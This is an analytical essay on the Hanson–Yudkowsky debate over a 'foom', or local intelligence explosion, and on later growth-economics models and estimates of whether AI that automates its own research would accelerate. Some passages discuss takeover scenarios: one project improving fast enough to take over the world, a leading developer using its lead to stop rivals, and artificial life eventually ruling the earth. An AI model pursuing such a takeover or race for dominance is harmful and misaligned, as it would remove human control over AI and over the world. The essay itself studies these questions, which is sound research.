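Hanson answered that learning by doing is the simplest standard model of endogenous growth, and that he had tried it in his paper. This is true, but he tried it only as a variation. In the main model, technology improves at fixed rates regardless of what the economy does. In the variation, it improves as total production accumulates. Hanson chose the numbers so that this version also gave 1% growth in technology, computer prices that halve every two years and an economy that doubles every sixteen. He then let machines take over a very small part of human work:

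| Share of output due to human labour | Doubling time, fixed progress | Doubling time, learning by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 years | 16 years |
| 0.241 | 14 years | 13 months |
| 0.24 | Slightly under 14 years | No steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

Hanson noted the dramatic result and went back to fixed progress "to remain conservative".

Hanson's paper is therefore an example of underconstraint, although Yudkowsky didn't point this out. Its two versions of a standard model fit the same past, yet one leads to fast but steady growth and the other to growth that accelerates without limit. Growth theory did not rule out an explosion, so Hanson needed his argument about leaks to reject a foom. But the whole economy speeds up in both versions, so neither supports the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind.

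Yudkowsky's demand was also fair. Hanson had extended a standard model to machine workers, and Yudkowsky wanted to extend it to fast ones. It is hard to see why only one of these extensions should count as vetted. Yudkowsky's example of researchers running on chips also relies only on Moore's law and research time, so Hanson's complaint about optimization power does not apply to it.

### Are faster researchers the same as more researchers?

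Hanson defended leaving out a separate variable for thinking speed by explaining that economists' simplest models use one quantity for all labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that considered only speed would implicitly hold everything else constant.

Yudkowsky replied that having more researchers is not the same as having faster ones, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month. Frederick Brooks used the same comparison in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In science, Yudkowsky said, researchers pick the best ideas of each generation and build on them. More researchers might make the best idea of each generation somewhat better, but faster ones get through more generations.

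He also had an argument that does not depend on how science works. Someone with chips a hundred times as fast can run the same researchers a hundred times as fast, run a hundred times as many researchers, or combine the two. They will choose whatever gives the most progress, so the gain must be at least as large as the gain from speed alone.

If λ is 1/2, a hundred times as many researchers make ten times as much progress, while researchers a hundred times as fast might make up to a hundred times as much. In the chip example, with β at 0.1 to match the historical ratio, growth becomes infinite in about 7.2 years if extra speed counts only as extra researchers, and in about 3.2 years if it counts in full. Past data can't show which assumption is right, because no past researcher was faster.

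Hanson granted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of research workers differently from their number. Yudkowsky's argument about choice is sound for thinking, but it doesn't show that a hundredfold increase in speed would be like a hundredfold increase in time. A hundred extra years would also give factories a hundred years to run, whereas faster researchers would have to wait for the factories.

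### Hockey-stick plans

Also on 4 December, Hanson posted "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans". He compared Yudkowsky's claim that an AI will either flatline or foom to dot-com business plans, whose sales charts stayed flat for a while and then shot up like the blade of a hockey stick.

He imagined a company that analyses many models of demand for its product. In almost all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. Investors who put in a million dollars lose most of it in the slow models and make billions in the fast ones. The company concludes that it is an excellent investment even if the chance that a fast model is correct is only 0.1%. If the return would be two billion dollars, a 0.1% chance of it is worth two million, twice the investment.

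Hanson's objection was that hardly any million-dollar investments ever return billions. If only one in 100,000 does so, the same chance is worth $20,000. The company has counted the models it can think of and has not looked at how often real companies succeed. Hanson added that few nations or species ever grow a thousandfold, and that the silence of the universe suggests that explosive growth is rare. (The silence could also mean that intelligent life is rare, so it is weak evidence about what happens once somebody builds an AI.)

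Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs won't suddenly start growing rapidly. But he argued that no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth, since Microsoft and Google achieved it, however many foolish plans other companies wrote. He thought companies stop growing because of poor incentives, their own size, regulation and taxes, and that most of these would not apply to a single mind.

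This reply usefully changes the question. An investor wants to know whether one company will succeed, but someone worried about a foom wants to know whether any AI will ever undergo one. If each of a thousand independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. But Yudkowsky had no way to show that the chance per attempt was 0.1% rather than a millionth of that, or zero.

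Hanson replied that being able to find models with an explosion in them is little evidence about whether one will happen, and that he was not saying "nothing ever explodes". If the past fits both explosive and gradual theories, nobody can dismiss an explosion by pointing to the past, but constructing a theory that contains one does not make it likely either.

Hanson also did not think loops of growth were special. Better transport, for instance, lets people trade over larger areas, which allows more specialised firms, including firms that improve transport. Yudkowsky reserved "recursion" for a new feedback loop that connects the final output of a process to the design of an optimizer near its beginning, as when minds start to make minds. Hanson answered that his transport loop was also new when it began. He granted that growth had accelerated over human history, but said most of the acceleration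 had come in three sudden jumps, so he would look for another jump, spread across the world, instead of a smooth rise.

### When the rules change

Economists had seen trends break long before this debate. In the 1960s they found that years of high inflation tended to have low unemployment, and many thought governments could choose a little more of one in exchange for less of the other. But the pattern held partly because workers and employers did not expect the inflation. When governments let high inflation persist, people began to expect it and raised wages and prices accordingly. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

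Robert Lucas generalised the point in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). An economist cannot safely use a relation fitted to past data to predict the effect of a new policy, because people will change their behaviour in response and the relation may no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The usual remedy is to model what should stay the same under the new policy, such as people's preferences and the available technology, known as the model's microfoundations.

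Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the outside view with the Lucas critique and argued for studying microfoundations instead of similar historical events. The comparison fits the simplest reading of Moore's law, because "chips double every two years" is a relation fitted to past data that might not hold if someone else did the research.

Yudkowsky returned to the example of Fermi's reactor. A small fraction of the neutrons from splitting uranium come out late, and because Fermi's pile needed these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, its output doubled only every two minutes. If the pile had reached the same k of 1.0006 with the immediate neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An increase in k of well under one per cent would have made the pile uncontrollable, and someone watching only the graph of neutrons would have had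 no warning.

The Lucas critique is less damaging to Hanson's growth modes, because he expected the present rate of growth to break and used earlier breaks to guess the size of the next one.

The Lucas critique also does not prove that Yudkowsky's alternative is right. An economist who replaces a fitted relation must still find and measure quantities that stay the same when conditions change. In the chip example, α and β could both change once machines do the research. Neil Ericsson and John Irons, in "The Lucas Critique in Practice" (1995), searched the economics literature and found virtually no evidence that the critique had mattered in practice. Fitted relations can break, but they often hold up better than the theory suggests.

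In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed a sensible response to this difficulty. Each side would write down curves for how much a mind gains by investing in its own improvement, and state which curves they thought history had ruled out. He described three positions in terms of k. In the "intelligence fizzle", returns rise only with the logarithm of the effort. If 1,000 units of work on itself give an AI about 9.97 units of improvement, reinvesting these raises the total to only about 9.98, and the process stops there. In the "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, k is slightly above one and AIs gradually speed up the whole world economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

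### Hanson's later replies

In June 2012, Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite set of past events and insists that AI will resemble them. He wrote that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson denied this in his 2013 post *Foom Debate, Again*. He said he treated such events as a "useful if weak" guide to how often growth suddenly and lastingly speeds up, what causes it and how widely people share the gains, and did not believe that a hidden law made them alike.

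Hanson also put his case in a form that answers the argument about new causes. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in the world. But dozens of factors had appeared or become more important over the last few million years, and growth had jumped only three times. If there were, say, sixty such factors, and one of them caused each jump, then a new factor would have about a one in twenty chance of causing another. Hanson would raise this estimate if economists' categories suggested that the factor was unusually powerful.

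This is a reasonable starting point, but the result depends on who decides what counts as a factor. Yudkowsky grouped the ability to redesign minds with the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans, a small class in which every member changed everything. Hanson recognised that the dispute came down to what counts as a "basic" change. He thought people should judge this from the academic literature on growth, since economists study how large systems increase their general abilities. Until AIs actually began to improve themselves substantially, he thought, that literature should inform views of the new case more than the reverse. He allowed that a new problem may need some new concepts, as long as people do not largely ignore the old ones. But the literature cannot settle the matter where its own models disagree, as the two versions in his 1998 paper do.

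Hanson returned to the problem in "Conflicting Abstractions", which followed his 2014 post "I Still Don't Get Foom". He wrote that concepts from economics and computing seemed to give different answers about how fast a small AI project could grow. He thought such conflicts may go unresolved for a long time, because people in each field have reason to protect its reputation and it is usually easy to deny that a conflict exists. One reader accused him of trying to win the argument by explaining it away as a social phenomenon. Hanson answered that his description favoured neither side.

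Another reader doubted that the fields were in conflict. Economists can easily model a foom, this reader pointed out, though they would need unusual assumptions to get one. The reader thought someone could write an economic model that both sides would accept, and that they would then disagree only about the values of its parameters. In the same discussion Hanson learned of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. He said it clarified Yudkowsky's views and confirmed that Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead mainly because of its AI's architecture, which Hanson had never considered that important.

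## Growth models applied to AI that improves itself

Hanson's reader had hoped for a model that both sides could accept while they argued about its numbers, and Yudkowsky had asked for something similar in 2013. Economists and AI researchers have since built several such models, most of them based on the growth equation that Jones published in 1995. The argument now depends less on which concepts to use and more on the size of a few quantities that researchers can try to measure.

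### What Yudkowsky asked for

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky complained that people had written several formulas for speed-ups in the economy or in technology, but almost none for Good's intelligence explosion. His central question, taken from the philosopher David Chalmers, was whether a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and whether that machine could do the same.

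Yudkowsky thought existing evidence bore on this, and gave computer chess as an example. Each doubling of computing power raises a chess program's rating by roughly the same number of points, so steady gains from hardware alone require exponentially more of it. Returns seem to diminish rapidly if only hardware is counted, but chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, so programmers had found large gains without more computing power.

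He also asked people to set aside some questions at first, such as whether governments would stop an AI from improving itself. Otherwise a debater could argue that explosions don't matter because somebody will prevent them, and then that prevention doesn't matter because explosions are impossible.

Yudkowsky still defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, but he also conceded that he had invented this definition for other purposes and that it might not suit this one. The narrowness of the target a search hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables", so he thought it might be wiser to reason about kinds of growth that people can observe. Hanson had made much the same point in 2008, when he asked Yudkowsky to connect his abstractions to some data. Yudkowsky said he hoped economists would take up the problem when he announced the report on LessWrong.

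### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple formula the next year, in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, with better designers counting for more. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Yudkowsky's sense of "optimization power" depends only on results, so a team that works for ten years and produces nothing has applied a lot of it in Bostrom's sense and none in Yudkowsky's.

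At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. Suppose that the system then does all the work, that its effort equals its intelligence, and that it starts with an intelligence of 1 and a recalcitrance of 10. If we measure time in months, the results depend on what happens to recalcitrance as the system improves:

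| Recalcitrance each time intelligence doubles | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.25 months |
| Stays the same | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Doubles | 10 months | 20 months | 40 months |

The formula therefore doesn't predict an explosion without an added claim about recalcitrance. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level. For instance, if plenty of cheap hardware already existed when a team found the last missing piece of software, the team could run the finished system on all of it at once. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* found the evidence from industry ambiguous. Costs in many industries have fallen exponentially, but production has grown faster, and part of the fall comes from progress elsewhere in the economy.

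### "I Still Don't Get Foom"

Hanson replied to Bostrom's book in July 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", on Overcoming Bias. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and that they might greatly speed up economic growth. He objected to what he called a "local explosion", meaning a foom by one project with only a tiny share of the world's resources.

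Hanson's main argument was that, to take over, one project would have to improve its software faster than the rest of the world combined. People everywhere already try as hard as they can to write better software and to find better ways of writing it. Better software may help people write still better software, but if it helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project, the project gains little on them. The project could keep its improvements secret, but then it would earn nothing from selling them and have less money to grow.

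Hanson also doubted that anyone could improve intelligence in one place. By intelligence he meant average ability across many mental tasks, which brains and computers perform by combining modules, each with a particular job. He thought a system that innovates well across a wide range of tasks would need thousands of good modules, far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

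Hanson had worked in AI research for nine years and had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. He made an exception for brain emulation, where a sudden jump seemed plausible because an emulation that almost works isn't much use.

One reader replied that fast change often comes from using existing things in a new way, as when Malcolm McLean made the container the unit of shipping and world trade reorganised around it. But ports took decades to convert, and McLean's competitors had time to buy containers too, so the example supports Hanson's view at least as well.

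Developments since 2014 have weakened Hanson's argument about modules. Developers now train one large model on a large amount of text, and it acquires thousands of skills in the same training run, so a better training method can improve nearly all of them at once. His argument about everybody else has held up better, since nearly all developers soon adopted the transformer.

In Bostrom's formula, a system's rate of improvement depends on the effort applied to it and on its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement. Hanson asked why one system would receive so much more effort, or have so much lower recalcitrance, than all the others. The formula can't be used to answer this because it has no term for the rest of the world's progress.

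### Economists let AI do the research

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models production and research as many tasks, with machines gradually taking over more of them. The results depend heavily on whether the tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If people must still do a tenth of research and machines do the rest instantly, moving all the researchers to that tenth makes research ten times as fast, but no faster, however good the machines become. If machines can do every task, growth can accelerate without limit, depending on how much harder new ideas become to find.

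Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a more detailed model in "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds" (2023). He included spending on chips, improvements in chips and software, and the gradual automation of research on both. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. That is very fast by the standards of economic history, but far slower than the week in Hanson's description of foom.

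### The threshold

The simplest version of these models needs only Jones's equation, in which λ measures the returns to more researchers working at once and β how much harder ideas become to find:

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI has taken over all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, so we can write S = s × A, where s is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

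growth rate of A = c × s^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, the software improves at a steady exponential rate. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

When λ is 1, Bostrom's recalcitrance is proportional to A^(β − 1) in this model. It therefore stays constant when β is also 1, the case with steady doublings in the table above.

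Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, then take:

| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 16% shorter | 16 months |
| 1.25 | 0.4 | 7% shorter | 22 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | The same | 30 months |
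| 0.8 | 0.625 | 9% longer | 46 months |

Growth changes only gradually as r passes 1. With r at 1.25, all the doublings would in theory finish within four years, but the early ones would be hard to tell from steady growth. A foom would need either r well above 1 or a very short first doubling, as well as a lot of room for the software to improve.

Growth theory allows all of these outcomes. The figures of Bloom and colleagues put r at about 5 for computer chips and below 1/3 for the American economy as a whole, so one paper has examples on both sides of the threshold. Without an estimate of r for AI research, Hanson could not rule out an accelerating loop by citing growth economics, and Yudkowsky could not establish one by pointing out that the loop was new.

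### Early estimates

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is easy to estimate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) showed in *Estimating Idea Production* that this estimate can be badly wrong. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of how efficiently it played between 2013 and 2024, and they measured research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, which gives an r of about 2.4. But growth was not steady, partly because the program improved suddenly when its developers added a neural network in 2020. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to the data, they got an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which is below the threshold.

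For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over many years, and they counted the authors of published papers as a measure of effort. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using the data:

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
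| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, used in planning | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers excludes slowing growth, and the data for logic solvers are particularly crude. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time by combining Moore's law with a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

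In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r for AI software is probably above 1. They drew on evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, measured effort by the number of human researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster than effort did. They concluded that AI which fully automated its own development might produce far more advanced AI within months, even with no more chips. They saw two major obstacles, limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model, but thought that more efficient software could shorten both experiments and training.

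Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated what would follow. They began with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimated three things:

- Software progress would at first go 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a middle estimate of 8.
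- The ratio r, which they reduced to allow for scarce computing power, would lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2.
- Software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits.

They estimated a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. They thought thirty years of progress in one year would need a major change in how people build AI. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and did not put much faith in the exact numbers. The most speculative number is the distance to the limits. Even so, their forecasts fall between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions in the 2008 debate. Research speeds up a great deal, but the transitions of days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible are well outside the middle of their range.

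### Does computing power hold research back?

The threshold assumes that extra AI researchers can always find useful work, but in practice they need chips to run experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers can make up for scarce chips by thinking harder, for example by designing better or smaller experiments, σ is above 1. If every new idea needs a large experiment, σ is below 1, and extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

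Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this does to the threshold when the number of chips is fixed:

| Thinking and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ greater than β |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | λ times the weight of thinking in research greater than β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below 0, so that new ideas become easier to find |

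They thought the last condition fairly implausible, since it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages. If σ is high, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate was 2.58. But the models also grew enormously, so an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

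They got both answers from the same 27 observations, so the data cannot show which version of the model is right. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You, of Epoch AI, later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. Whitfill and Wu warned that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed much over time.

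Hardware might limit the loop in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, an AI that discovers excellent algorithms may not benefit much from them until somebody builds more chips.

### Objections to the estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader case for doubt in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), arguing that people who expect an intelligence explosion haven't adequately supported their growth assumptions. He argued that ideas become harder to find, a single slow part can hold up a whole process, and hardware can't expand forever. He also pointed out that exponentially more computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

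The last point depends on the scale. A chess player who gains 400 rating points multiplies the odds of beating the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in points mean exponentially better odds. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty, since it is often unclear whether to put a measurement, its logarithm or its exponential into Jones's equation. This uncertainty also limits their side of the argument, because software that is a thousand times as efficient can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI, but we cannot infer from this how much more intelligent the next AI will be.

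Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got ranges extending well below and above 1. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warned that relaxing a few statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress almost tenfold. Much of the progress may also have come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, r partly measures how fast companies can buy or produce good data, and there is no strong reason to expect that rate to follow the same equation.

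### The 2026 evidence

These estimates mostly concern AI that has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper of September 2026 by economists and researchers from the testing organisation METR and several universities, asked how strong the loop is now. They divided it into three links and multiplied their strengths:

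1. **From research effort to better algorithms.** Efficiency and effort had both roughly tripled each year, which gives a strength of 1.
2. **From more capable AI to more research effort.** They had almost no direct evidence for this.
3. **From better algorithms to more capable AI.** They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests, and found that it rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold.

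Growth keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. The second link must therefore be stronger than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

To see whether it does, they used Anthropic's own figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI to programmers were uncertain. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points produced the whole gain, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but that the benefit per point was rising, and they did not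 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result is quite sensitive to the first link. They used a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also mention a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all sources of software progress. If the second figure is right and effort still triples, the first link has a strength of about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort is growing faster than before. If effort grew ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 31%.

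Cunningham and colleagues also suggested estimating the strength of the second link from spending. They would multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by 0.15 to 0.3, a range from older studies of computing power. By this method, the link can reach 0.15 only if companies spend about half or more of their research budgets on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

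The developers have published other figures on how much AI contributes to their research:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| How often Claude chose better than human researchers in AI research decisions | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Optimization problems on which people had 8 to 40 hours | Recent models generally did better than people |
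| Complex debugging problems | Recent models had low success rates |

These results suggest that AI does a growing share of the work, but they don't show how much faster the research goes. An engineer can merge eight times as many lines of code without discovering anything more. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster.

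The loop might also strengthen in only one area. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at problems where it can check its answers quickly, such as coding and mathematics, while its effect on ordinary business grows slowly. A foom needs broad capabilities, because faster training alone does not enable an AI to take over the world.

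*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) makes a related distinction between two effects of better AI software. A company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and the AI can take over some tasks that only people could do before. The model treats research tasks as complements, so extra copies cannot make up for the tasks that still need people. The speed of an explosion then depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over those tasks. The usual threshold leaves this out because it assumes that AI already does every task. The model does not cover shortages of computing power for training or experiments.

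### Whose side do the models support?

Hanson was right about the vocabulary. Researchers who model self-improving AI use Jones's equation, production functions and elasticities of substitution, which economists had used for decades on other subjects. None of the estimates described here uses optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense, and Yudkowsky doubted in 2013 that it suited the purpose. The economists' concepts at least let people who disagree identify which number they disagree about, which Hanson had asked for in 2008 without much success.

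The models are nonetheless built around Yudkowsky's question, because their results depend on how strongly the output of research improves the researcher. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising, and plausibly inventing, the term "recursive self-improvement", and they also cite Hanson's 2008 article. In the models, the self-improvement loop can change the type of growth, as Yudkowsky argued when Hanson said he didn't see why this loop was special. But it does so only if its strength passes a threshold, which Yudkowsky never tried to measure. He expected self-improvement either to stop or to explode, but in these models growth can also speed up or slow down gradually over several years.

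The models are of little help in assessing Hanson's strongest objection, that others would keep up. Davidson and Houlden simulate a single developer and leave out its rivals, but their figures give some idea of how much a lead might matter. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of past AI progress to software, so software progress at eight times the usual speed, with no new chips, means overall progress at about four times the usual speed. A developer that is three months ahead when this begins would soon be ahead by about a year of ordinary progress. That serious advantage would shrink when the second developer automated its own research, unless the first had used the time to prevent this. Nobody has estimated how much of the first developer's progress would leak to the second in the meantime.

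Economists have tested Jones's equation by Hanson's methods on chips, crops and medicine. There is also some evidence for software, but it is weaker. Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80% of the Stockfish record and used it to forecast the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the equation as under a model in which research effort has no effect. When the same researchers tried a similar comparison on productivity in the whole American economy, they could not show that the number of researchers had any effect.

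Researchers have fitted the equation to a period when people did AI research with help from AI, but the forecast is for a period when AI does the research, with or without help from people. The values of λ and β might carry over, but σ could easily change, since AI systems might need more or fewer experiments than people do. As Hanson recommended, researchers are applying concepts tested on near cases to a far one, but the parameter values are largely untested for the period being forecast. Yudkowsky's complaint about underconstraint applies to these values too, since the two estimates of σ fit the same companies' records but imply opposite futures.

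People can now reduce this uncertainty, which they could not do in 2008. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives some research teams more staff and others more computing power at random, then compares their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest giving the teams AI labour instead of staff, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. Each new generation of AI also gives another chance to check whether the benefit per point is approaching 15%. If it passes 15% and progress does not speed up, the model is wrong.

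### Hanson's later views

Hanson still doubts foom. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a March 2023 podcast episode (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), he argued that people should start with a very low probability for such an event, given the history of the world. He also said that firms are already superintelligences, which can do far more than any one person yet improve only slowly.

Firms are good evidence that a large organisation doesn't automatically become better at improving itself. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a firm cannot copy its best engineer a thousand times or redesign how its staff think. Hanson's view that a project needs many separate improvements would still apply to an AI, but the AI could try them much faster than a firm.

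Hanson rejects foom but is not confident that people will stay in charge. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanania writes that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually take over the earth, and that the earth's rulers will probably not be much like us. Hanania still considers him much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, because Hanson does not claim that any of this is certain to happen in our lifetimes.
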